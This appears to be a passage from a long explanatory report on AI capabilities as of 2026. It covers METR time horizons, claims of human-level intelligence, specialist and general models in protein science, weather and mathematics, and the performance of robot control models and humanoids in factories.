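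Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using a larger set of tasks.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need many tasks longer than that, and METR has few. When it enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves most of those, its horizon is longer than they are, but the estimate depends on a handful of results and on the assumed curve relating task length to success rate.

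The horizon estimate can be very sensitive to small changes in the success rate. On a curve as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.5, raising the success rate at a given length from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon. If METR had ten tasks of that length, one more success would be enough to double it. METR's caution is therefore about its method of measurement and doesn't suggest that models have stopped improving.

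The tasks are also unusually clean. Most have a clear goal and a result that a computer can check, and nobody changes the requirements halfway through. A 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply the same horizon in tax advice or event planning.

### Why reliability lags behind

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that people want to hand over completely. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which was only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

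To see why this is surprisingly short, suppose that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, whatever the task. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, discussed earlier, makes the same assumption. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes is

2^(−*t*/289)

This equals 80% when *t* = 289 × log₂(1/0.8), which is about 93 minutes. METR's figure was less than a third of that. The two horizons METR published are enough to reconstruct its curve and compare it with the constant failure rate.

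| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts, but its success curve implies that it would complete very long tasks more often than that rate predicts. This is evidence against LeCun's formula, which predicts that success collapses as tasks get longer.

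Uneven ability could produce this pattern. Suppose the model never fails at half of the tasks, perhaps because they resemble tasks it was trained on. On the other half, it fails at a constant rate that gives it a 50% horizon of 37 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, its success rates on the two kinds of task are 100% and 60%, which average 80%. For 289-minute tasks, they are 100% and almost zero, which average 50%. These invented numbers reproduce both of METR's horizons, although neither kind of task has a horizon near five hours.

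METR's figures cannot prove that this is the cause. The time a person needs is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and some short tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to length. A few tasks with faulty scoring would also lower the success rate at every length. Or the model might make most of its errors at the start, by misinterpreting the instructions, and be fairly unlikely to fail after that. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the failures cluster in particular kinds of work.

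If a model fails at random, its users have to check all of its work. But if its failures cluster in recognizable kinds of task, an employer can give it other tasks with little supervision. A model that averages 80% might then be right almost every time on some kinds of task and too unreliable to use on others.

Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average score although one fails only at very hard tasks and the other fails at easy ones, so a user cannot tell from the averages which to trust. They propose measuring generality by how tightly a model's successes are concentrated at the easy end of the difficulty scale before its performance drops. The idea is sensible, but their formula rates a model that solves everything up to a high level of difficulty as less general than one that solves everything up to a low level, because the stronger model's successes are more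 widely spread.

Some of the unevenness in AI's abilities comes from comparing machines with people. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while chess is easy for them. Evolution gave people a long head start on the skills they needed to survive. Human abilities may therefore look just as uneven when measured against a machine's. But jobs were designed for people, so an AI that replaces a worker needs the skills people find easy as well as the impressive ones.

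### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that it does. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth but not perfection, because no person is good at everything and it would be unfair to demand that of a machine. They also think that intelligence requires neither a body nor a humanlike way of learning. As evidence, they cite models that pass for human in typed conversation, solve olympiad mathematics problems and help with research. In one test of typed conversation, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

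Goldfeder and colleagues disagree that skill with language is enough. They cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This reply will persuade only those who already think AGI must include physical work. A paralyzed person cannot make the coffee either, and nobody doubts that person's intelligence. Their more relevant point is that people adapt well to unfamiliar surroundings. That was a strong point in February, since the best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later. Astra's results have weakened it considerably, at least for simple games on a screen.

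*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a better reply. A claim that AI matches a well-educated adult has to be shown across the whole range of abilities, and the systems of 2025 did not match one across that range. Chen and colleagues can answer that no individual has every skill, but the skills GPT-5 lacked were ones that almost every adult has, such as remembering last week's conversation.

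Even so, a lack of memory may not mean a lack of intelligence. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories, yet they can still reason, converse and solve problems, and we don't call them unintelligent. But they would struggle to hold most jobs. Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case that models have something that deserves to be called general intelligence, but their evidence is much weaker support for the claim that one system can do most of the cognitive work that people are paid for.

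Morris and colleagues' standard for "competent" AGI, matching the median skilled adult, is closer to that second claim. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of their paper rated current systems "emerging" rather than "competent" AGI. GPT-5.4's results on GDPval in March 2026 would meet the standard for many individual desk-work tasks, but nobody has shown that AI meets it for whole projects or for work that depends on what the worker learned last month.

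OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more tentatively at Astra's launch in September that people may look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science. Astra's results on the Remote Labor Index and on the memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues would be better evidence for or against this than another high score on a test where it is already close to the maximum.

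## Specialist tools and general models in science and mathematics

People who expect AI to remain mainly a set of scientific tools often point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite it in their case for specialization. In mathematics, however, general language models did better at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad than the strongest AI entry of 2024, which consisted of systems that only did mathematics. Which example is the better guide to other fields depends on why the two differed.

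### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is easy, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

The 2020 version begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If position 12 usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but both charges are reversed in some species, the two positions probably touch, because reversing only one charge would have made them repel each other and damaged the protein.

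A neural network then repeatedly updates two tables, one holding the aligned sequences and the other an estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related. When the network revises the entry for a pair, it also uses the entries linking that pair to each other amino acid, because the distances between any three amino acids must form a triangle. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network gives each amino acid a position and an orientation in space. AlphaFold feeds the result back through the network several times and attaches a confidence score to each part of the shape.

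In 2020, AlphaFold competed in a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug molecules. It relies less on aligned sequences than the earlier version, and builds a structure by starting with randomly placed atoms and correcting their positions step by step.

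Some of AlphaFold's design is general. Language models also weigh the relations between items in a sequence, and image generators also start from random noise and correct it. The search for related sequences, the treatment of amino acids as small rigid pieces, and the training data are specific to proteins. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured and deposited in a public archive over about 50 years. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialized data.

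### AlphaFold's successors are specialists too

AlphaFold 3 now has strong competitors, including ESMFold2, which the nonprofit research organization Biohub released in 2026. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) explains that ESMFold2 does not need aligned sequences because it uses what it learned in pre-training. The pre-training resembles BERT's, except that the model fills in hidden amino acids instead of words.

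*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a technical report from Anthropic, compared these programs on the practical task of predicting which artificial proteins attach to their intended targets. The test used 3,532 proteins that scientists had designed for 13 targets, and 391 of the designs attached. For each target, each program ranked the designs by its confidence in the predicted attachment. A ranking's score is calculated by going down the list, noting at each design that attached what share of the designs so far had attached, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.1.

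AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, ESMFold2 scored 0.61 and a faster version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62. Combining both versions with another new specialist program, Protenix v2, gave 0.66. The comparison somewhat favors the newer programs because they had five runs for each design, while the AlphaFold 3 scores came from the best of three samples in a single run.

No developer appears to have reported a general language model that predicts protein structures this well by itself. When Anthropic had Claude design proteins in 2026, Claude ran ESMFold2 and similar programs to predict their shapes. The method behind language models has therefore transferred to proteins, but engineers still had to train a separate model on protein data rather than use an existing language model.

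### Weather forecasting

Specialist models also lead in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Google DeepMind's GenCast instead learned from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and 12 hours ago, generates a plausible state 12 hours ahead, and repeats this step until it has a 15-day forecast. Forecasters run it many times to see the range of possible outcomes.

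Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in December 2024 that its learned weather model, GenCast, was more accurate than the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. That figure doesn't measure how large the improvements were. The European Centre began using its own learned model daily in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models. Both learned models still depend on conventional methods to estimate the atmosphere's initial state.

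A general language model is trained on a great deal of writing about weather, but that writing does not include the tens of millions of numbers in one snapshot of the atmosphere at GenCast's level of detail.

### How general models caught up in mathematics

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned through reinforcement learning, using Lean's checks to identify successful proofs. For the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, people translated the problems into formal code by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored one point below the gold-medal threshold.

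In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score, reading the problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) describes the test conditions.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | OpenAI's language model (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
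| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Form of the proofs | Formal code | Ordinary prose |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Graders | Two outside mathematicians | Three former medalists |

The problems change every year, so the seven-point difference is only a rough measure of progress. Google DeepMind's general model, Gemini, also scored 35 points in 2025, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its work. AlphaProof combined a pre-trained language model with search, so it was not a pure specialist.

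OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the company had done "very little IMO-specific work" on its model, and that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train an agent for everyday computer tasks and an entry in a programming contest. If so, one training method improved several different abilities, although the only evidence outsiders have is OpenAI's own statement. Weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had considered Olympiad problems too hard for AI to solve in real time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* recounts that he thought training a model to write long proofs would require more human graders than anyone could hire. OpenAI apparently avoided this problem but did not explain how.

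Research mathematics is harder than the Olympiad. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

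Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But faulty problems cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved all the others would have scored 58%. Astra is also the general model that learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it was not built only for mathematics.

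### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, written by a model it has not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, and a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers.

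OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, about one group of results for every 11 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts. The true share with errors is probably higher, because mathematicians need months to read so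 many papers closely.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he worries about serious errors in those without Lean proofs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

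Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but not that the code expresses the theorem the author intended. For example, if someone wants to prove that every number in a list is even, but a mistake in the code leaves the list empty, Lean will accept the proof because an empty list contains no odd numbers.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which is central to particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders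 cannot check that claim yet because the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it.

The manuscripts are weaker evidence about general models than Astra's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts or named the model. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

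### Research that is slow to check

The record is much weaker where no computer can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to satisfy. Claude does a large share of the coding at Anthropic, but this result is still a reason not to infer that it can do the rest of the research.

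In biology, the main dispute is over what Claude found and how much help it had. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had given Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

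Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports both his account and Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and had not given its biology team access to those conversations.

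Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thinks it more plausible that the company's scientists supplied more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests, according to Scripps News. Anthropic's report does not include the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the agents had. The pattern is more likely to be real because two groups found it, but this also means that Claude's finding was new only to the published literature.

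*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help novices do hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. About half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks, which included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

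So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet-only group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though chance could explain the difference (P = 0.059). The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and they estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

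The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Their users ordered supplies sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups found YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits The Gradient's argument that much practical skill never gets written down. The trial tested how much models helped novices, and those models are now more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence of what an expert could do with a current one.

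### Why some fields still need specialists

These fields differ in whether people can check answers quickly and cheaply, and in whether ordinary text contains what a model needs to learn.

| Field | Is checking cheap? | Does text contain what is needed? | Best performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with checkable answers in mathematics | Yes | Yes | General models |
| Open-ended AI research | No | Mostly | People |
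| Weather forecasting | Yes, within days | No | Specialist models |
| Protein structure | Yes, where laboratories have measured it | No | Specialist models |
| Hands-on laboratory work | No | Only partly | People |

Progress is faster where results are easy to check, because this makes reinforcement learning easier. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. But easy checking helps specialist systems just as much. Weather forecasts are easy to check against the next day's weather, yet language models do not lead in forecasting. Specialist systems have kept their lead in fields where the essential data are measurements, while general models have overtaken them in fields where the subject is expressed in writing. A handful of fields is too few to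 establish a rule, but the pattern fits how general models learn.

If this explanation is right, the specialists' advantage could shrink, because developers can train a general model on measurements as well as text. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw signals from two laboratory instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and test its purity. One file was in an undocumented format, which the model worked out for itself. It measured the purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory had found 96.33%. This was a single routine sample, so it shows only that a general model can sometimes do a job that normally requires specialist software.

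### General models that run specialist tools

A general model can run a program to predict a protein's shape instead of predicting it itself. In the work Shanehsazzadeh describes, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Making a binder is often an early step in developing a drug.

For each target, Claude read the literature and chose where on its surface a binder should attach. It then installed and ran specialist programs. Some generated possible shapes for the binder, some proposed amino-acid sequences likely to fold into those shapes, and others, including ESMFold2, predicted whether each design would attach to the target. Claude revised the most promising designs and submitted 30 for each target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins.

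Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) attached to their targets. Anthropic gives the typical rate as 10–15%. Claude succeeded at least once against 14 of the 15 targets. For one of them, a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition. All 90 of Claude's designs failed against the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface.

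The experiment doesn't show how much of this success was due to Claude, because it didn't compare Claude with experts, or a simple script with standard settings, running the same programs on the same budget. Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for a single target and had about 16,000 words of instructions, including the formula for ranking designs. Success rates also depend on the targets. ESMFold2's developers at Biohub report that 36–88% of their small binders worked, on five targets they selected.

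General models can also improve the specialist programs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that, in just under four weeks, one of the company's internal models made more than 30 of these programs run about four times as fast on average. This could strengthen specialist systems, since lower running costs make them useful to more laboratories.

AlphaFold's success is therefore only weak evidence that science will rely on separate tools, each with its own human expert. Specialist programs still make the predictions, but a general model can take over much of the work of choosing, combining and running those programs. With access to enough of them, a general model could work across many sciences without being the best predictor in any.

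A general model would still need someone to do the experiments. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, uses robots for standard measurements, but much of biology consists of tasks a laboratory does only once. According to Scripps News, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that a good student does such fiddly jobs almost instinctively, and that from what he has seen, robots "aren't really close".

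## Factory robots and general-purpose robot control

Robots are common in factories, where a job may repeat the same movement thousands of times a day, though they may still struggle with the fiddly jobs that a laboratory does only once. In September 2026 the International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that the number of robots working in factories worldwide had reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

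These numbers show how far automation has spread, but they are weak evidence that AI has advanced most in manufacturing, because most of the machines use little or no AI. The federation's totals do not separate robots with learned control from the rest, but Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* that most industrial robots that handle objects still follow fixed scripts.

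Replacing those robots would take years. The federation's forecast implies about 2.9 million installations from 2026 to 2029. Even if all these new robots used learned control, older robots would still outnumber them at the end of 2029 unless factories scrapped old machines more than twice as fast as in 2025. New software for existing arms could speed up the switch to learned control.

### Why a new product means new engineering

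Most conventional robots still replay a fixed sequence of positions, as Unimate did, with little information from sensors. If a kettle factory introduces a model with a higher, thinner handle, engineers have to change the positions, and perhaps the gripper and the stand that holds each kettle, then test the result before production can start.

Cameras can remove part of this work. *Pickalo* (2026) describes a system that picks parts out of a bin by estimating each part's position and orientation. In 30 half-hour runs with one kind of part, it made a median of 600 picks an hour with a 97% success rate. It slowed down as the bin emptied because its gripper had trouble reaching parts near the walls. A system like this can handle parts lying at random angles, but it still only picks parts out of bins.

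Other jobs vary too much for fixed scripts. At the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, dedicated machines did most of the work on an electric-motor line, but a person still threaded three flexible cables into each motor and soldered them. The cables bend differently every time, and the gap around each cable tip is 0.3 to 0.6 millimeters.

### How a robot control model works

A robot control model, which researchers usually call a vision-language-action model, is trained to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements across many tasks. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a recent model of the same name that they built at the American company Physical Intelligence.

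Suppose we ask a kitchen robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The model controlling the robot receives the instruction, images from up to four cameras, some earlier frames from each, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives the next small step, such as "open the air fryer", from a person or another model. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which shows details that are hard to put into words, such as where to grip a handle.

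A vision-language model that Google had pre-trained on images and text encodes all this information. A smaller network then produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds until they form 50 successive commands for the robot, much as AlphaFold 3 starts with randomly placed atoms. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands last one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the model provides a new batch based on new images, so it can adjust the movement about two or three times a second if the potato slips.

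Much of π0.7's training data comes from demonstrations, in which people steer robots by remote control. The model also learns from videos of people doing chores and from images and text on the web. It learns indirectly from trial and error too, because Ai and colleagues trained it on recordings of earlier models as they practised making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry through reinforcement learning.

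They also kept clumsy and failed attempts, and labelled each with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. Without such labels, conflicting examples can make a model worse. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a model that averages the two will knock it over. This is negative transfer, as in the earlier example with one adjustable number, and the labels can again remove the conflict by giving the model an extra input. In a test on laundry folding, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, but the model trained with labels kept improving. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

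The single model matched separate specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it finished more boxes and laundry per hour. This is evidence that a broad model need not be worse at each task than a narrow one, although the company ran the tests itself and the broad model had learned partly from the specialists' attempts.

The researchers also trained one copy of the model without the most varied 20% of the robot data, and another without a random 20%. The copy without the varied data did much worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no data, such as wiping headphones with a cloth. Both copies had the same amount of data, so the difference suggests that practice on some physical tasks transfers to others.

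### Results with unfamiliar objects and rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed most instructions correctly. Its success rate was often above 90% on tasks it had seen in training, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a large two-armed robot, although it had no training data of that robot handling laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators steering that robot through the task for the first time. This doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand. The researchers also acknowledge that the training dataset is so large that it is hard to know which tasks are truly new.

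An earlier comparison, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), suggests that broad training helps with unfamiliar objects. On four tasks, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag, Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in the standard setup and about 58% with new objects. ACT, a smaller model without broad training, fell from 48% to 5%. Broad training was not enough by itself, though, because two other broadly trained models succeeded only about 13% of the time even in the standard setup.

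A much larger independent test, reported in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave far lower results. It consisted of 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, in September and October 2026. At each site, an operator chose a task that used whatever objects were there. Two models then attempted it in turn on the same robot, without practice, and the operator did not know which model was which.

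No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, or using tools. Success averaged 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. These percentages are not directly comparable with the company's, because operators could choose very hard tasks and the newest Physical Intelligence model in the test was π0.5, which is older than π0.7. But a test in which strangers choose the tasks better indicates how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar home.

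General language models did about as well as models built to control robots. In 901 comparisons, the language model got further in the task in 394, the robot control model got further in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points more of the task than their opponents, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. This is surprising evidence of breadth, since these models also write software and prove theorems, but they performed poorly at physical work.

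Nguyen and colleagues then gave the five robot control models 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, with five tasks for each type of robot. They tested each model 25 times per task.

| Robot | Best model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% |
| Research-grade single arm | π0.5 | 84.0% |
| Two arms | π0.5 | 93.6% |
| Humanoid | None | 0% |

The averages don't show how much success rates varied by task. On the research-grade arm, one model opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 88% of the time.

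The models' rankings also changed from one robot to another. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.24, about the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only five models, and π0.5 came first or second on all three types of arm. Still, these results show much less sign of the general factor that appears in language models' benchmark scores.

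### Speed compared with a person

Even a robot that usually succeeds may be too slow to be useful. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four had trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations with these objects. The analysis covered about 1,000 runs, including 396 in which people steered the same robot by remote control.

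The best two models averaged about 77 seconds per item, compared with 10.5 seconds for people. That average includes failures, because each item the robot lost counted as 240 seconds. The best model placed only about half its items within 30 seconds. Arkhangelskiy, who works for a robotics company, used each model's default training settings, and better settings might have helped. Pickalo's six seconds per pick came from a different task and robot, but the gap suggests why a factory would still choose a specialist system for a fixed job.

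Kim and colleagues, who all work for Neuromeka, automated the company's cable-soldering station. Fixed scripts handle the predictable movements, and small learned models handle the three steps that vary, which are picking up the motor, inserting the cables and aligning the soldering iron. Each of these steps needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data.

The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes on the live production line and made 108 motors. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, while experienced workers took 141. Of its 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded. That is a success rate of 99.4% per operation, which the paper's abstract incorrectly presents as the pass rate for finished products. If the two failures were in different motors, 98.1% of the motors were free of faults.

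Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on the same small amount of data and tested both systems 150 times on each step. Their own system succeeded more than 99% of the time on every step, and π0.5 did worse on all of them. The engineers had made the job easier for their specialist system by giving it the location of the target hole and a close-up image of it, while π0.5 had to work from the whole scene. But developing and installing the specialist system took more than a year, so automating another station this way would take far more work than the short training time suggests.

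Even a successful robot may raise a factory's total output only slightly. Kim and colleagues estimate that their system raises output at its stage of production by 81–99%, because the operator can run a machine and inspect motors while the robot solders. But each motor takes about 53 minutes to make in total, so the factory's output rises by only about 5%.

### Humanoid robots at work

Carmakers are interested in humanoids mainly because their factories were designed for people, and rebuilding a factory hall around conventional robots can cost more than the robots themselves. A humanoid could in principle work in the existing space. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, Chinese companies shipped about 18,000 humanoids in 2025 and expect to ship 62,500 in 2026. Few of them do factory work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids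 are still in laboratories and showrooms.

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts over about 11 months. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates that this was about one part every 50 seconds. The robot did only this task, in an area that people had prepared and supervised, while the workers around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unexpected. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told journalists in June that humanoids were still slower than people but improving quickly, according to Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles*.

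A Chinese maker of wheel bearings uses 15 humanoids to load more than ten types of part. City News Service reports that each load takes a humanoid 35–40 seconds, a skilled worker about 15 seconds, and a conventional arm as little as 10. The humanoids are meant for small factories that change products too often to justify a conventional arm. But the humanoids needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

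Over a year, the robots handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At 35–40 seconds a load, these figures make sense only if the 1,000 hours are the combined total for all the robots. Each robot would then have worked less than 70 hours, which is a long trial rather than regular use.

Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports Xiaomi's own success rates for its humanoids, 98% at a station that fits nuts to car parts and 90% at sorting console covers and folding bins. Renault plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, but it already runs 11,000 conventional robots.

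Centrum.cz adds that nobody has publicly shown that humanoids on a production line pay for themselves. Their bodies could do many jobs, but so far each robot has done only one or a few simple ones. They are therefore evidence of interest in general-purpose robots, but only weak evidence that such robots exist.

### Inspection and maintenance without robots

Factories use much of their AI for tasks that involve no movement, such as visual inspection, in which a camera photographs each product and a model looks for scratches, cracks or missing parts. Defects are rare and varied, so engineers often train the model only on pictures of good products. PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues at Amazon introduced in 2022, compares each small patch of a new picture with stored patches from good products and flags any that match none of them. On a standard test set covering 15 kinds of object and material,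 it rated a random defective item as more suspicious than a random good one up to 99.6% of the time.

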